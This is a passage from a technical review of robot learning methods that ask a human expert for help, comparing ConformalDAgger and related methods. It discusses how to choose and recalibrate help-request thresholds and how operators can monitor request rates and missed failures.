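When the goal moved in three stages, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger after the second move but about as much after the first and third. When the expert did not change, all the methods needed little help beyond the random feedback. They also performed similarly when only the robot's starting position changed. Disagreement can detect an unfamiliar starting position, so online correction had less to add. Online correction helped most clearly after a sudden change in what the expert wanted.

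In the hardware test, a robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. After 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe, the person switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. LazyDAgger asked for a similar amount, but not in every episode. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. The "ensemble" in this test was three samples from a single policy, so the result is weak evidence of how separately trained networks would have performed.

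More feedback did not always make the intervals more accurate. In simulations with an unchanged expert and feedback on 50% or 90% of steps, the many small downward corrections made the intervals too narrow, so more of the expert's actions fell outside them than intended. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies over the long run, while robots usually work for limited periods. Their method also resets the limits at the start of every episode, so it has little time to converge.

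The guarantee concerns the expert's actions, not task failures. A straight wipe might clean the board as well as a zigzag, yet every zigzag movement could count as an error. Conversely, a robot whose grasp on a ring is two millimetres off may stay within its interval and still drop it.

ConformalDAgger also needs the width at which the robot asks for help to be set by hand. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the real robot, so that the robot asked few questions before the expert changed. At 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked for help on 70% to 80% of steps even in the first round. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the change. ConformalDAgger was fairly robust between 0.03 and 0.15, but at 0.18 or above it could fail to ask and had to rely on the random feedback.

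A designer could replace the hand-set number with a quantile of the interval widths recorded before any change, and should then keep that value fixed for a while. If she recomputed it continuously, the threshold would rise with the widths and prevent the extra requests the method is supposed to produce.

### Choosing when to recalibrate

A fixed threshold needs no new data, but it can stop suiting the policy as the policy changes. Cai and colleagues give two examples from a driving simulator with a fixed variance threshold. A novice agent did not ask for help when the car in front suddenly turned right, and a more proficient agent asked for help on a curve that the expert believed it could handle. In these two selected trajectories, the novice needed a lower threshold and the more proficient agent a higher one.

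| Schedule | New labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | None | Retraining can change the scale of the scores |
| New request-rate quantile after each policy update | None | The miss rate can rise unnoticed |
| New miss-rate threshold after each policy update | At least 9 failures for a 10% limit | Changes between updates go uncorrected |
| Continuous correction | Judgements on a share of cases, indefinitely | Rare failures make it slow or unstable |

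Recomputing the request-rate quantile takes only a few hundred to a few thousand new scores, which the robot can record while it works. The drawback is that requests don't decline as the policy improves, whereas they do with CRSAIL's fixed threshold.

Recalibrating the miss rate takes much more data. If 5% of unaided episodes fail, collecting nine failures takes about 180 episodes after every update, and collecting 50 takes about 1,000. Li and colleagues recorded 50 new runs per update for competing methods, which would yield only two or three failures at that rate. ASkDAgger's moving window reduces the number of new episodes needed by adjusting old scores for the trend instead of discarding them.

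Continuous correction spreads the labelling over time, but the designer has to choose the step carefully. Suppose she applies the intermittent rule to the miss-rate level $a$, with a step of 0.05 and a judgement on 25% of episodes. One labelled miss would reduce the level from 10% to −8%, and the robot would ask for help in every episode. At 12.5 labelled failures per 1,000 episodes, it would then take about 400 episodes to collect the five labelled catches that raise the level to 2%, where the lowest of 50 recorded scores can serve as the threshold again. With a step of 0.005, a labelled miss would reduce the level only to 8.2%, but the threshold would respond slowly to a real change.

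Li and colleagues' tests on four real tasks give some indication of how schedules affect human effort. Their measure, return on human effort, is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of episodes in which the robot asks. Between the initial policy and the last, the four-task average rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Reward-DAgger, whose settings stayed fixed. For ThriftyDAgger, it fell from 0.55 to 0.51, even though the policy's unaided success rate rose from 49% to 53%. One would expect this from a method that aims for a constant request rate, but with 20 trials per task and round, it could also be chance. The methods also use different signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

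For most robots, it makes sense to recompute the request-rate quantile after each policy update and keep the threshold fixed until the next one. The designer can collect judgements in the meantime and recalibrate the miss rate once she has enough failures. Continuous correction is better when the expert's preferences change often and each takeover supplies many labels.

### How a steady request rate can hide a worsening policy

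Suppose an automatic rule adjusts the threshold to keep requests at 100 per 1,000 episodes, and the number of episodes that would fail doubles from 50 to 100.

| | Before | After, threshold fixed | After, requests held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Requests | 100 | 123 | 100 |
| Share of requests wasted | 73% | 57% | 53% |
| Failures without a request | 23 | 47 | 53 |

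A fixed threshold sends the operators 23 extra requests, which gives them a reason to investigate. The automatic rule keeps their workload the same and wastes fewer requests, so the robot seems to have improved. Operators can detect the problem only from the rising threshold and the missed failures.

A falling request rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the robots' policies have improved or only that the system has become less sensitive. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose criteria for an anomaly adapt as the robots improve, so that they ask for less help. In the paper's tests, the policies also improved. A designer using such a system should still check that missed failures aren't rising as requests fall.

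Automatic correction of the miss rate has a similar weakness if it learns only from cases in which the robot asked. Qiao and colleagues studied the general problem, in which a system chooses an action, sees only that action's outcome, and uses it to adjust its limits. In their simulations, adaptive conformal inference kept the average error in the log on target. But in a case where the system could choose an action as rarely as once in 1,000 rounds, intervals meant to contain 90% of that action's outcomes contained only about 42%. Acting alone in a high-score state might be similarly rare for a robot, because it would normally ask for help there.

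Their remedy is to divide each observed error by the probability that the system would observe it, as in intermittent quantile tracking, and to keep a separate limit for each action. This requires every action to have a known, nonzero probability in every situation. Random audits can meet this requirement for episodes without a request, and letting the robot continue after some requests can meet it for the rest. In one of their settings, Qiao and colleagues found that a minimum probability of 1% worked, but they warn against treating that figure as universal. When audits are rare, a single error can also move the limit a long way, because an error with a 1% chance of being observed counts as 100 errors.

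### A monitoring routine

For each batch of episodes, the designer should record the request rate, the share of wasted requests and the number of failures without a request. Operators can mark each request as needed or wasted when they answer it, although they will sometimes be wrong about what the robot would have done without help. If failures aren't obvious, someone has to audit a random sample of the episodes without a request.

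She can set the limits from normal variation. In a batch of 1,000 independent episodes with the threshold at 1.42, the numbers would stay within the following ranges about 95% of the time.

| Measure | Usual value | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 81 to 119 |
| Share of requests wasted | 73% | 64% to 82% |
| Failures without a request | 23 | 14 to 32 |

Real episodes come in bursts and differ between shifts, so she should widen these ranges to match the variation in her own past batches. If the three measures were independent, about one batch in seven would fall outside at least one range by chance. She should therefore respond to a single small deviation with a check rather than an immediate change of threshold.

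Changes take longer to detect when she audits only a few episodes. If she audits 10% of the episodes that had no help request, she will normally find about two failures per batch. A limit of seven would give a false alarm in about 1% of batches, but it would detect a doubling of missed failures only about 20% of the time. Adding up the failures from four batches and using a limit of 18 would raise that to about 60%, with a similar false alarm rate.

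When a number leaves its range, she can look for the cause in this order:

1. Run the current ensemble on old recordings. If their scores have changed, recompute the request-rate quantile, and recalibrate the miss rate if the robot has to meet a limit on it.
2. If only new cases have different scores, look for new objects, lighting, sensors or worn parts. Collect new unaided runs under those conditions before changing the threshold.
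3. If the scores look normal but failures have increased, compare the operators' recent actions with the robot's proposals. The ensemble may agree on an outdated or wrong action, in which case new demonstrations or another warning signal will help more than a lower threshold.
4. If requests cluster just after takeovers, check the hand-back rule and record scores from those states.

An automatic rule that holds the request rate steady also needs an upper limit on the threshold. If more and more cases score between the original threshold and the current one, the robot needs more operators or easier work.

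The number of missed failures that triggers a pause should depend on how much harm the failures do. A designer might recalibrate after 33 missed failures in a batch of dropped blocks and pause the robot after 50, but pause it after a single missed failure that could have injured someone. The robot shouldn't resume just because the request rate is back to normal, since raising the threshold would achieve that too. Before restarting the robot, the designer should test it on new episodes with known outcomes.

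Each log entry should include the policy version, the threshold in force and the probability that someone would judge the case. The version is needed to tell which scores are comparable, and correcting for the cases that nobody checked requires the probability.
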